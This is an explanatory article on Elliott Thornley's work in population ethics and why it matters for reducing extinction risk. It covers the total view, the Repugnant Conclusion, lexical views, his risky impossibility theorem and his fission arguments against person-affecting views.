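# Elliott Thornley's population ethics and the case for reducing extinction risk

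## Why the value of future people matters for extinction risk

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices that affect how many people ever exist, or which people do. Population ethicists ask whether it is good to add happy people to the world, and how a small population with very good lives compares with a huge one with modest lives. The modern field grew out of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It matters in practice because human extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, and how bad that would be depends largely on the value of those generations' lives. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has written a series of papers on both population ethics and human extinction.

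### A choice between two donations

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* begins with a choice between donating $4,500 to the Against Malaria Foundation and donating it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and in the example the donation saves one child, who lives another 70 good years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and in the example the donation raises the probability that humanity survives the coming century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The example also assumes that if humanity survives, the future will contain a hundred quadrillion (10¹⁷) good lives of about 70 years each.

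To compare a sure thing with a long shot, one usually turns to expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. The malaria donation yields 70 years. The nuclear donation yields

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁷ = 10 expected lives, and 10 × 70 = 700 expected years.

Seven hundred is more than seventy, so the money should go to preventing nuclear war. Thornley calls this a quick argument and doesn't claim that it settles anything. The figures are stipulated, and "ten expected lives" is a strange quantity, because the donation almost certainly changes nothing but has a minuscule probability of making the difference between extinction and a hundred quadrillion lives.

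Almost all of the 700 years would go to people who do not exist yet and never will if humanity goes extinct. Suppose that extinction would kill all eight billion people now alive, and that each of them would otherwise have had 70 more years. Their share of the expected benefit is 10⁻¹⁶ × 8 billion × 70 years, or about half an hour. The comparison between the two donations therefore depends on how much a year of a future person's life counts relative to a year of the child's. If it counts the same, the nuclear donation is ten times better. If it counts a tenth as much, the two donations are equally good. If it counts for nothing, the donation that saves the child is far better, because it provides 70 years compared with the nuclear donation's half an hour.

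Population ethicists generally agree that future people, once they exist, will matter as much as we do, but they disagree about whether the good lives those people would lead give us a reason to make sure that they exist.

### Welfare, totals and the Repugnant Conclusion

Philosophers use "welfare" for how good a life, or part of a life, is for the person living it. Positive welfare means a good life, negative welfare a bad one, and zero a life that is neither. A population axiology is a ranking of possible populations by how good they are, including populations of different sizes. The simplest is the total view: add up everyone's welfare, and the population with the greater sum is better. Here are three populations, with invented numbers:

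| Population | People | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80 | 800 |
| B | 12 | 70 | 840 |
| C | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

On the total view, B is better than A. Many people can accept this, since the lives in B are only a little worse and there are more of them. But the total view also ranks C above both, and each person in C has a life barely worth living. However wonderful the lives in A are, and even if A has ten billion people, a large enough version of C will have the greater sum. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any population of wonderful lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. His example of such a life was one of "muzak and potatoes".

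One might hope to drop the total view and be done with it. Parfit himself showed that this is harder than it looks, because the conclusion also follows from premises that have nothing to do with adding up columns. In his doctoral thesis, *Papers in Population Ethics* (2023), Thornley gives a short derivation from two of them:

- **The Equivalence of Personal and Contributive Value.** A life makes a population better if and only if it is good for the person living it. Likewise, it makes a population worse if and only if it is bad for that person.
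- **Archimedeanism about Populations.** Take any population, and any life that makes populations better. Enough lives of that quality add up to a population better than the one you started with.

A life barely worth living is still good for the person who lives it. If personal and contributive value are equivalent, adding such a life makes a population better. If Archimedeanism is also true, a population with enough of these lives is better than any population of wonderful lives, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject one of the two premises.

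Defenders of lexical views reject Archimedeanism. On one such view, no amount of the lower goods in a life (such as sensual pleasure) can make up for a loss of the higher goods (perhaps autonomy and meaning). If wonderful lives contain some higher goods and barely good lives contain none, then no number of barely good lives can be as good as the wonderful ones. Lexical views are a real alternative, but Thornley and others have proved impossibility theorems showing that every ranking of this general kind violates some condition that seems hard to give up.

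The total view implies both the Repugnant Conclusion and the quick argument because, on that view, enough additional good lives can outweigh any loss to the people already here. This is partly why critics of longtermism press the Repugnant Conclusion so hard. Still, the future lives in Thornley's example are good, not barely good. Someone who thinks that no number of barely good lives could be better than a wonderful population can consistently think it a vast loss if 10¹⁷ good lives never happen.

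### From the donation to longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including by ensuring that there is one, is a key moral priority. The longtermist argument for preventing extinction is the donation example with the stipulations replaced by claims about the actual world:

1. If humanity avoids extinction in the near term, a very large number of people will probably live later, most of them with good lives.
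2. Their welfare counts in the same way as the welfare of people alive now.
3. What we do today can change the probability of extinction, at least slightly.
4. So the expected value of even a small reduction in that probability is greater than that of most other things we could do with the same resources.

Thornley's figure of 10¹⁷ people comes from what he calls the Good Future, in which Earth supports ten billion people per century until it becomes uninhabitable a billion years from now. A billion years is ten million centuries, and ten million times ten billion is 10¹⁷. The alternative is the Short Future, in which a disaster such as runaway climate change, nuclear war or an engineered pathogen ends humanity a century from now, soon after the present generation has lived out its life. Whether humanity can expect anything like the Good Future, and whether a given project makes it more likely,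 are empirical questions that population ethics can't answer. The philosophical dispute is over whether future people's welfare counts in the same way as ours.

Combined with expected value and a duty always to do what is best, that claim is extremely demanding. Thornley supposes that everyone alive is on course for a wonderful life, and that we could all make our lives so much worse that they were only just worth living. In return, the probability of the Good Future would rise by some amount *p*, at the expense of the Short Future. Our sacrifice would be almost as bad as losing eight billion wonderful lives, and the expected gain would be *p* × 10¹⁷ wonderful lives, so we would have to make the sacrifice if *p* were greater than about 8 × 10⁻⁸, or eight in a hundred million. (Thornley gives eight in ten million, which is ten times higher than his own figures yield and makes the requirement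 look milder than it is.) He calls this implication Our Sacrifice and finds it implausible.

One can resist this conclusion in several ways. One can doubt that expected value is the right guide when probabilities are this small. One can also deny that morality always requires us to do what is best, and hold that the sacrifice would be very good but not a duty. Neither response discounts future people, and either could still leave preventing extinction as a more modest priority. But many people most naturally respond that lives which need never exist don't weigh against the child's in the way the quick argument requires.

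### Counting future people differently

Person-affecting views turn that response into a theory. On different versions, the moral weight of a person's welfare depends on whether the person exists now, actually exists, or will exist whatever we choose. Defenders typically hold that we are never required to create happy people, all else equal. These views draw part of their appeal from two claims: that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody, and that existing can't be better for a person than never having existed. If both are right, nobody loses out when we don't create a happy person. Jan Narveson summed up the attitude in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Person-affecting views also have the attractive implications that we need not ruin our own lives for a slim chance of the Good Future, and that the malaria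 donation is the better choice, since only the half hour counts in favor of the alternative.

Some intuitions also count against neutrality. Thornley asks us to imagine a button that would create a flourishing society far away, whose members, from the first generation to the last, would all have wonderful lives and no effect on anyone outside it. It seems wrong to him not to press it. He distinguishes this from the claim that couples ought to have children, because having a child ordinarily demands a great deal of the parents and affects other people, so all else is far from equal. The button case does leave out nearly everything that makes procreation a private matter. How persuasive readers find the case probably depends on how strongly Narveson's slogan already appealed to them, which is one reason Thornley doesn't rest his argument on it.

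Critical-set views discount future lives differently, by subtracting a fixed amount, or each amount in a fixed range, from every life's welfare before summing. This appeals because lives barely worth living no longer add up to a better population than a wonderful one. If the amount subtracted is 10, each life in population C above contributes minus 9, so adding more of them makes the population worse. These views therefore reject one of the Repugnant Conclusion's two premises, the equivalence of personal and contributive value, since they imply that a life can be good for the person living it and still make the population worse.

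Critical-set views weaken the quick argument less than person-affecting views do. If we measure welfare in good years and keep the subtraction at 10, each of the ten expected future lives is worth 60 rather than 70, so the nuclear donation is worth 600. The child's 70 years still count as 70, because the child already exists and the subtraction applies to that life whichever charity gets the money. Only a subtraction above 63 would make the nuclear donation worth less than the child's 70 years. A critical-set view therefore lowers the value of survival without removing it, whereas most person-affecting views imply that we aren't required to bring future people into existence just because their lives would be good. So refuting a person-affecting view should do more for the longtermist argument than refuting a critical-set view with a modest subtraction.

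### Thornley's career and papers

Thornley did his doctorate from 2019 to 2022, according to his page at Oxford's philosophy faculty. He wrote it at the university's Global Priorities Institute, under Hilary Greaves and Teruji Thomas. In 2023 he was a Philosophy Fellow at the Center for AI Safety in the United States, and then returned to the institute as a postdoctoral fellow. He has since moved to MIT, where he is a postdoctoral associate, according to his Future of Life Institute profile. While still at Oxford, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had mostly worked on future generations and would now mostly work on AI. This change follows from his earlier work, since he regards reducing existential risk as extremely important and AI safety as the most effective way to do it. He continues to write on the ethics of future generations.

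These are the papers that bear on extinction, with the main claim of each:

- *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* (2021): lexical views have troubling implications, but views that accept Archimedeanism have similar ones, so the trouble gives little reason to switch.
- *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021): no ranking of population prospects, meaning options that may bring about different populations with different probabilities, meets every condition on a short list of plausible ones.
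- *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* (2022): critical-set views face serious objections, and a view on which the goods and bads in a life trade off only imprecisely does better.
- *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* (2023): two recent theories of why it is wrong to create miserable people, but not wrong to leave happy people uncreated, give implausible verdicts once there are three options.
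- *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024): choices between creating a worse-off person and creating a different, better-off one make trouble for person-affecting views of every kind.
- *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*: if people could divide in two, these views would either face close analogues of the problems they seem to avoid or turn out not to be very person-affecting.
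- *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*: critical-set views make the value of a population depend implausibly on where one life stops and another starts, which is a reason to move towards the total view and to give more priority to survival.
- *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, written with Carl Shulman: governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes than they do, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show it, without longtermism.

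## Why no ranking of risky population choices satisfies every plausible condition

Many philosophers who dislike the Repugnant Conclusion have looked for a ranking of populations that avoids it without implying something just as bad. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six theorems which suggest that they won't find one. In each, he takes a few conditions that any acceptable population axiology should meet and proves that no axiology meets them all. The proofs depend on an assumption about welfare that defenders of lexical views reject. Thornley's 2021 paper on population prospects doesn't rely on this assumption.

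### Arrhenius's theorems

Arrhenius favours his Sixth Impossibility Theorem, which has five conditions:

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, then the first is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** Raising enough people from barely good lives to very good ones makes up for a slight loss to one other person, however well or badly off that person is.
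- **Non-Elitism.** Raising enough worse-off people to just below the level of the best-off makes up for one of the best-off dropping slightly, to that same level.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** For some number of bad lives, adding good lives instead is always at least as good, however many good lives one adds.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** For some number of very bad lives, adding enough very good lives to a population is at least as good as adding those very bad lives along with any number of barely good ones.

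The total view meets the first four conditions and breaks the fifth, because enough barely good lives will outweigh both the very bad lives and any given number of very good ones. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Population Ethics under Risk* that the average view, which ranks populations by average welfare, breaks Weak Non-Sadism. Adding a few miserable people to a happy population can lower the average less than adding many people whose lives are good but below average.

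The proof of the Sixth Theorem is intricate, but Arrhenius's First Theorem has a short proof that works in a similar way. The theorem combines Egalitarian Dominance with two other conditions. According to Quality, some number of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of barely good lives. According to Quantity, for any population of equally good lives, some larger population with slightly lower welfare is at least as good. Applying Quantity repeatedly, starting with the excellent lives, gives larger and larger populations with lower and lower welfare, until the lives are barely good. By transitivity (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z), this last population is at least as good as the first. If every life in it were slightly better, but still barely good, the resulting population would be better by Egalitarian Dominance, and therefore better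 than the excellent lives, which contradicts Quality.

This argument works only if a finite number of slight steps leads to the barely good lives. Arrhenius assumes Finite Fine-Grainedness, which says that a finite series of slight steps connects any two welfare levels. The Sixth Theorem also depends on this assumption, because each use of Non-Elitism or General Non-Extreme Priority lowers somebody's welfare only slightly, and Arrhenius uses them enough times to get from a very good life to a very bad one.

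### Haydn and the oyster

The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul in heaven who has to choose between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who is successful, cheerful and popular and dies at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, containing only mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but lasting as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life better by the same small amount, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

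Lexical Totalism makes these two thoughts consistent. It represents each life by a pair of numbers, (higher goods, lower goods), and compares the higher goods first, using the lower goods only to break ties. If Haydn's life is (5, 0) and the oyster's is (0, 1,000), Haydn's is better, and would be even if the oyster's second number were a trillion. To compare populations, Lexical Totalism adds up the higher goods and the lower goods separately, then compares the totals in the same order.

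On this view, two lives differ slightly only if they contain the same quantity of higher goods, so no series of slight steps leads from Haydn's life to the oyster's. Finite Fine-Grainedness is therefore false, and Lexical Totalism meets all five of Arrhenius's conditions. A slight loss is always a loss of lower goods. Lifting others from barely good lives to very good ones adds higher goods, which outweigh any such loss. Lifting the worse-off to near the top adds higher goods or, if there are none to add, as many lower goods as needed. Weak Quality Addition also holds, because very bad lives subtract higher goods from the total and barely good lives contain none to replace them.

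Using pairs of numbers as values lets us rank a small chance of Haydn's life below the certainty of it. A 1% chance of Haydn's life, with the oyster's otherwise, has an expected value of (0.05, 990), which is lower than the (5, 0) of Haydn's life for certain. If we instead gave Haydn's life infinite value, both options would have the same infinite expected value.

Philosophers disagree about whether welfare has gaps. Autonomy, love and meaning all seem to come in degrees, and having slightly less of one seems to make a life only slightly worse. Defenders of gaps reply that what matters may be whether a life is meaningful at all, or whether it combines several goods, where losing any one would spoil the whole. Baker (2025), in *Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, isn't convinced by such examples, because relationships can range smoothly from indifference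 to perfect friendship, and those just short of friendship are valuable too. Baker thinks that full awakening, the final goal of Theravāda Buddhist practice, is a better candidate for a gap. The usual way to build a smooth series of worsening lives is to add seconds of pain to an excellent life, but on Baker's reading an awakened person meets pain without aversion and is no worse off for it. Shortening the life doesn't create a smooth series either, since for the Theravādin even a moment of full awakening is far better than any amount of time at the stage before it.

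Even if this is right, it helps the lexicalist only a little. Baker argues that welfare varies smoothly below full awakening, and that there are no gaps in welfare between bad lives, because aversion and craving can vary in length and intensity as finely as one likes. A Buddhist who accepts this can hold that awakened lives outrank any number of barely good ones, but still faces a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which enough barely good lives outrank a population of great but unawakened lives.

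### Replacing a loss with a risk

Thornley relies on the fact that the probability of a loss can rise in tiny steps even if the loss itself is large, so he doesn't try to settle whether welfare has gaps. He also thinks risky choices are the ones that matter in practice. A minister who makes childcare cheaper can't know exactly which children will be born as a result, and someone deciding whether to have a child can't know how many grandchildren will follow. Nobody chooses a population for certain, so we need a ranking of population prospects.

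Suppose that Maria's life is (1, 100), where the first number stands for her autonomy and the second for her pleasure. Without her autonomy, her life would be (0, 100). We could also raise a large number of other people from (0, 99) to (0, 100). Maria's loss would not be slight, so Non-Elitism doesn't apply to it, and a lexicalist can reasonably deny that extra pleasure for the others would ever make up for it.

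Thornley replaces Non-Elitism with a much weaker condition, Risky Non-Elitism. It requires only that for some small probability *p* and some number *n*, raising *n* of the others makes up for an increase of *p* in Maria's risk of the loss, whatever her risk already is. The probability can be arbitrarily small, as long as it equals 1/*k* for some whole number *k*. He weakens General Non-Extreme Priority in the same way, so that it requires only that raising *n* people from barely good to very good lives makes up for an increase of *p* in one person's risk of a drop.

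To see how these weaker conditions bring back the original ones, let *k* be 4 and *n* be one million. A 25% risk is far greater than Thornley needs, but it keeps the table short:

| Step | Maria's risk of losing her autonomy | Others at (0, 100) | Others at (0, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0 | 4 million |
| 1 | 25% | 1 million | 3 million |
| 2 | 50% | 2 million | 2 million |
| 3 | 75% | 3 million | 1 million |
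| 4 | 100% | 4 million | 0 |

Risky Non-Elitism implies that each row is at least as good as the row above it, so by transitivity the last row is at least as good as the first. Neither of those two rows involves any risk. In the last, Maria has certainly lost her autonomy and four million people have gained a little pleasure, which is the trade that the lexicalist refused. In general, *k* steps recover the original condition with *kn* others. The same reasoning recovers General Non-Extreme Priority, and Arrhenius's proof then works despite the gap.

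It matters that *p* stays the same at every step. Broome (2025) argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that some step-by-step arguments in ethics are invalid, including one that Parfit described for the Repugnant Conclusion. Such an argument can fail if its steps shrink. If Maria's risk rose by a quarter, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on, it would never get past a half. Thornley's steps are all the same size, so exactly *k* of them add up to certainty.

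They can also be extremely small. Thornley suggests a *p* of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a coin had that probability of landing heads and you had flipped it a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, your chance of having seen even one head would be below 10⁻⁷³. It is hard to deny that enough benefits to other people could make up for such a small increase in one person's risk.

According to the Risky Sixth Impossibility Theorem, no ranking of population prospects meets both of these risky conditions along with the three that Thornley leaves unchanged: Egalitarian Dominance, Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition. Thornley repairs Arrhenius's other five theorems in the same way.

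### What Lexical Totalism does with small risks

Lexical Totalism has to break one of the five conditions once we extend it to prospects by expected value, and a short calculation with Maria's case is enough to find one. If her risk is *r*, her expected quantity of higher goods is 1 − *r*. Raising the risk by *p* reduces this to 1 − *r* − *p*. Her lower goods stay at 100 either way, and each of the *n* others gains one unit. The expected value of the whole prospect therefore changes by

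(−*p*, *n*).

The first number takes priority and is negative, so the change is for the worse however large *n* is. With *p* at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, Lexical Totalism implies that no amount of extra pleasure, for any number of people, could justify the increase in Maria's risk. This violates Risky Non-Elitism. It also fits badly with how we live, since anyone who drives to a concert imposes a far greater risk than this on pedestrians along the way.

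Some lexicalists will accept the result anyway. Thornley discussed the paper in a forum post of May 2021, also titled *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, and a reader there noticed that the risky conditions resemble the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. On this axiom, if one option is better than another, it remains better when we add a small enough chance of something much worse. People who rank one good lexically above another have usually rejected the axiom already. Thornley's conditions will therefore be familiar to them, and they can reply that he is asking them to give up the central claim of their view.

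### Possible ways out

One could give up transitivity. Then each row of the table could be at least as good as the row above it, even though the last row is worse than the first. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have defended rankings that are not transitive, but such rankings have a serious drawback. Someone who accepted the four trades one at a time would end up with an outcome they would have rejected if offered it at the start. Denying that every pair of prospects is comparable doesn't help, because Thornley never assumes that they all are.

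A lexicalist might instead ignore tiny probabilities by treating any risk below one in a billion as zero. If each step adds 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to Maria's risk, the steps before number 10⁹¹ then do not make her worse off. But step number 10⁹¹ brings her total risk to one in a billion, which counts, so this increase of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is as bad as an increase from zero to one in a billion. Every later step up to near-certainty makes things worse in the usual way. Risky Non-Elitism requires the trade to be acceptable whatever Maria's risk already is, so the view still violates it. Ignoring tiny *differences* in risk, rather than tiny risks, would make every step acceptable, but the lexicalist would then have to give up transitivity to avoid the conclusion.

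Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, objects instead that some of the impossibility theorems have little more force than a sorites argument. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. We reject a premise rather than accept that a single grain is a heap, though "heap" is too vague for us to say where the premise fails. Thomas wrote before Thornley's paper came out, but the same objection could be made to its proof, which may have 10¹⁰⁰ steps. A lexicalist could say that Maria's extra risk stops being worth the benefits at some point, but that it is vague where.

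I think this reply is better than the first two, though it leaves the theorem standing.

If some step fails, Risky Non-Elitism is false, and vagueness only explains why it seemed true. The reply also doesn't help Lexical Totalism, which implies that every step definitely makes things worse. Lexicalists would need a different view, on which most tiny risks to higher goods are worth taking.

Thomas also argues against views of that kind. Parfit's last proposal was that barely good lives have undiminishing value, but that no number of them is as good as many wonderful lives. Let A be a population of wonderful lives, Z a larger population of barely good ones, and Z+ a population like Z with ten times as many people. Suppose that getting Z+ for certain is better than a gamble with a 1% chance of A and a 99% chance of Z. Then A can't be enormously further above Z in value than Z+ is. Thomas very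 generously sets the limit at a million times as far. But if barely good lives have undiminishing value, a population with a trillion times as many of them as Z+ is about a trillion times as far above Z as Z+ is, and so is better than A, which is what Parfit wanted to deny. Thomas accepts that there may be ways to block the argument, but doesn't think imprecision in value is one of them.

### Other theorems about risk

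Arrhenius and the philosopher Orri Stefánsson reach impossibility theorems for prospects in another way, by adding a dominance condition. Under this condition, one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world. Each population in the First Theorem's chain can be made into a gamble that produces that population if a coin lands heads and, if it lands tails, a fixed population that is the same in every gamble. By dominance, the ranking of the populations carries over to the gambles, which leads to the same contradiction. Uncertainty alone therefore does not solve the problem.

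It doesn't trouble lexicalists, however. Arrhenius and Stefánsson measure welfare with ordinary numbers, and they note that their framework entails Finite Fine-Grainedness. Lexical Totalism satisfies dominance and the First Theorem's other conditions, so it isn't ruled out. Their last theorem drops dominance and is closer to Thornley's. One of its conditions is that we can always reduce the probability of an excellent population somewhat, provided that we add enough barely good lives to the alternative. Lexical Totalism violates this condition. But they don't fix the size of the reduction, so the reductions could shrink too fast to add up to what the proof needs. Thornley avoids this problem by using a constant *p*.

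### Which condition to give up

Lexical views also face an older objection, which Thornley sets out in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*. A series of slight changes, such as adding a second of pain, can turn a wonderful life into a barely good one. If wonderful lives outrank barely good ones, the series must contain a good life that no number of lives of the next kind can better, though they differ from it only slightly. Either that life is better than any number of them, or large numbers of them are incomparable with it and adding more never makes them better than it. Archimedean views, such as the total view, face the same problem where good lives give way to bad ones. Adding seconds of pain to a long, turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows eventually makes it bad. Either a single second turns a good life into one that isn't good, so that one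 life of the first kind is better than any number of the second, or some lives in between are neither good, nor bad, nor exactly neutral. If there are such in-between lives, then for any Heaven and any Hell, some number of them is neither worse than Heaven nor better than Hell.

Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, thinks lexical views still fare worse. It is plausible that no number of bad lives could be better than a life that isn't bad, but much less plausible that such a large gap separates two almost identical bad lives. Baker's objection is strongest against lexicalists who want to avoid the mirror image of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which, for any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives is worse.

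Thornley's theorem leaves open which condition we should give up. In the forum post, though not in the paper, he calls the total view "as satisfactory as population prospect axiologies get". He would give up Weak Quality Addition and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. He would even accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which a population of awful lives and enough barely good ones is better than a population of wonderful lives, because he thinks every alternative is worse. He has since argued for part of this position in print, defending the total view against critical-set views in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*.

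The total view also has difficulties with small probabilities. Arrhenius and Stefánsson show that if we rank prospects by expected total welfare, a prospect that will almost certainly produce only miserable lives can be better than a guarantee of good ones, if it also has a tiny chance of producing enough barely good lives. Someone who finds this harder to accept than Lexical Totalism's verdict about Maria can agree with every step of Thornley's proof and remain a lexicalist.

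## Two arguments against person-affecting views

The total view and Lexical Totalism are impersonal views, which count everyone's welfare in the same way, whether or not their existence depends on our choice. Defenders of person-affecting views reject this. Thornley identifies two claims that many of them start from. The Person-Affecting Restriction is the claim that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody. Existence Anticomparativism is the claim that existing can't be better for a person than not existing.

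The Person-Affecting Restriction reflects the idea that we should care about welfare for the sake of the people who have it, and not treat people as containers for it. One reason to accept Existence Anticomparativism is that if existing is better for you than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for you, and it is hard to see how anything can be worse for someone who doesn't exist. Declining to create a happy person can therefore look like a victimless crime, and so perhaps no crime at all, as Thornley writes in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024).

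Almost all person-affecting views also avoid the harshest implications of expected total utilitarianism, on which we must always choose the option with the greatest expected sum of welfare. Besides Our Sacrifice, that theory implies what Thornley calls Repugnant Transition, in which people with wonderful lives must make their own lives barely worth living if this creates enough extra people whose lives are also barely worth living. It can also require us to create a new happy person rather than help someone who already exists.

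### Varieties of person-affecting view

Person-affecting views treat some people as extra and give their welfare a different moral weight. They differ over who the extra people are:

| View | Extra people |
|---|---|
| Presentism | Those who don't exist yet |
| Actualism | Those who never actually exist |
| Necessitarianism | Those whose existence depends on our choice |
| Comparativism | Those who exist in only one of two compared outcomes |
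| Harm-minimisation | Those who exist in one outcome, relative to an outcome in which they don't |

Harm here means the amount by which a person's welfare falls short of what it could have been. On harm-minimisation views, nobody suffers harm in an outcome where they don't exist.

If the welfare of extra people counted for nothing, it would be wrong to make everyone else slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. Many defenders of person-affecting views therefore hold asymmetric views, on which extra bad lives count in full but extra good lives do not.

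Views also differ over what creating people with good lives can justify. Suppose that creating Vivianne, who would have an excellent life, would lower Nicholas's welfare from 100 to 99. Hard views forbid this, however good her life would be. Soft views permit it if her life would be good enough, but never require it. Suppose instead that creating Vivianne would not affect Nicholas but would mean also creating Mana, whose life would be slightly bad. Hard views permit this if Vivianne's life would be good enough, while very hard views forbid it even then.

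Suppose that we must create either Amy, with a barely good life at welfare 1, or Bobby, with a wonderful life at 100. On narrow views, we may create either, since neither could complain that we should have created the other. On wide views, we must create Bobby, because these views treat Amy and Bobby as counterparts, much as if we were choosing between two levels of welfare for one person. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops a wide view that solves what Parfit called the "non-identity problem" and also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

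All these views have drawbacks that impersonal views don't share. Suppose present people will live wonderful lives whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person endures the small pain of a scratched finger. Hard views imply that enduring the scratch would be wrong. Nebel (2019) also shows, in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, that even when the same people exist in every outcome, the Person-Affecting Restriction conflicts with minimal requirements of impartial beneficence if some welfare levels are incommensurable. Defenders may accept such drawbacks because they think impersonal views have worse ones. Thornley tries to undermine that defence with his fission argument.

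### Anna, Lefty and Righty

The argument appeared in the journal *Ergo* in 2026, according to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. It uses an imaginary operation that Parfit made famous. Surgeons divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, have all her psychological features, and her stream of consciousness continues uninterrupted in both of them. Thornley calls each of their lives after the split a life-branch.

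In his first case, we can choose No Split or Split A. In his second, we can choose No Split, Split B or Split C.

| Option | Anna, before any split | Lefty | Righty | Sum, with Lefty and Righty at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 | 170 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

A person-affecting theorist has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra. If both are, only Anna's own welfare counts in the usual way, and it is higher without the split. Hard views then forbid Split A, and soft views permit us to refuse it. Yet Split A seems better for Anna. If the right half of her brain were destroyed and only Lefty woke up, she would have 70 followed by 100, with everything that could matter in survival intact. It's hard to see how Righty's waking up too could make this worse for her. As Parfit asks, "How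 could a double success be a failure?" Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022), in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*, go further and argue that two successful transplants are better for the original person than one. So a view that forbids Split A forbids something that is better for Anna and very good for Lefty and Righty, even though person-affecting views are motivated by concern for how our choices affect people.

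Counting just one of the two as extra would be arbitrary, since the halves of Anna's brain could be alike in every relevant way.

A compromise is to give each of them half weight, either by saying that each is half-extra or by saying that exactly one is extra, though it is indeterminate which, and treating this as a fifty-fifty chance. Half-weighting gives the right answer about Split A, which scores 170 against 80 for No Split. Thornley's second case is meant as a counterexample. Split C scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, less than the 80 of No Split, so hard views with half-weighting forbid it. But Split B with Lefty alone would give Anna 10 + 90 = 100, which is more than No Split gives her, and adding Righty, whose life-branch is also good, shouldn't make it worse for her. Split C then seems better for her than Split B, because Righty gains 50 and Lefty loses only 30. By transitivity, Split C is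 better for Anna than No Split.

One could deny that Righty's arrival leaves Lefty's importance to Anna unchanged. Perhaps she has a fixed amount of concern for her future and must divide it between them. Thornley replies with a case about suffering. Suppose that only Lefty will exist, with welfare −100. Anna can make Righty exist too, but then Lefty will have −180 and Righty −10. If she divides her concern equally, the outcome improves from −100 to −95, though it seems plainly worse for her. A defender could divide Anna's concern only among good life-branches, but would then need a reason to treat good and bad branches differently.

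In a forum reply to Thornley, Michael St Jules proposes counting only the best-off splittee as non-extra when none has a bad life. Split B then scores 100, No Split 80 and Split C 70, so we should choose Split B. This fits Thornley's view that some split is better than none. But if Split B isn't available, the rule still favours No Split over Split C, so it faces the same objection as half-weighting.

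Another response is to revise the metaphysics. On David Lewis's multiple-occupancy view, if Anna is split, Lefty and Righty both exist before the operation, as two people sharing one body. Lewis holds that Righty exists only if the split happens, but the view could be revised so that both exist either way. Righty would then have 80 in No Split and only 10 + 10 = 20 in Split B, so somebody would be worse off in Split B, and forbidding it would no longer violate the Person-Affecting Restriction. But the revised view has a strange implication. Suppose that Anna would have welfare −100 if unsplit, and that if we split her immediately, Lefty and Righty would each have −99. The revised view implies that the split is better for both of them, though it seems to nearly double the suffering for no gain. Thornley cites Briggs and Nolan's *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (2015) for other implausible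 consequences of multiple occupancy.

### If neither is extra

The remaining answer is that neither Lefty nor Righty is extra, so their welfare counts like anyone else's. This avoids the trouble with Anna but brings back the implications that made impersonal views unattractive.

Suppose everyone in a world is at the start of a life that will be wonderful if we leave them alone. If we instead split each person many times right away, every life-branch will be barely worth living. Most person-affecting theorists add up the welfare of non-extra people, so enough splits will make up for the loss. If a wonderful life has welfare 80 and each life-branch has welfare 1, 81 life-branches per person are enough. Thornley calls this implication Repugnant Fission. The resulting world could look almost exactly like the one that Repugnant Transition produces.

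Fission Sacrifice does the same for Our Sacrifice. In this case, people reproduce a little like amoebae. Each person splits after 70 years, and one splittee dies soon afterwards while the other lives 70 more years and splits again. The Good Future now contains 10¹⁷ wonderful life-branches of 70 years each, all continuous with people alive today, and an equal number of very short ones with neutral welfare. Present people can raise the probability of this future by *p* if they make their current life-branches barely worth living. If we add up welfare, use expected value and must do what is best, we have to make the sacrifice once *p* exceeds about 8 × 10⁻⁸, the same threshold as for Our Sacrifice.

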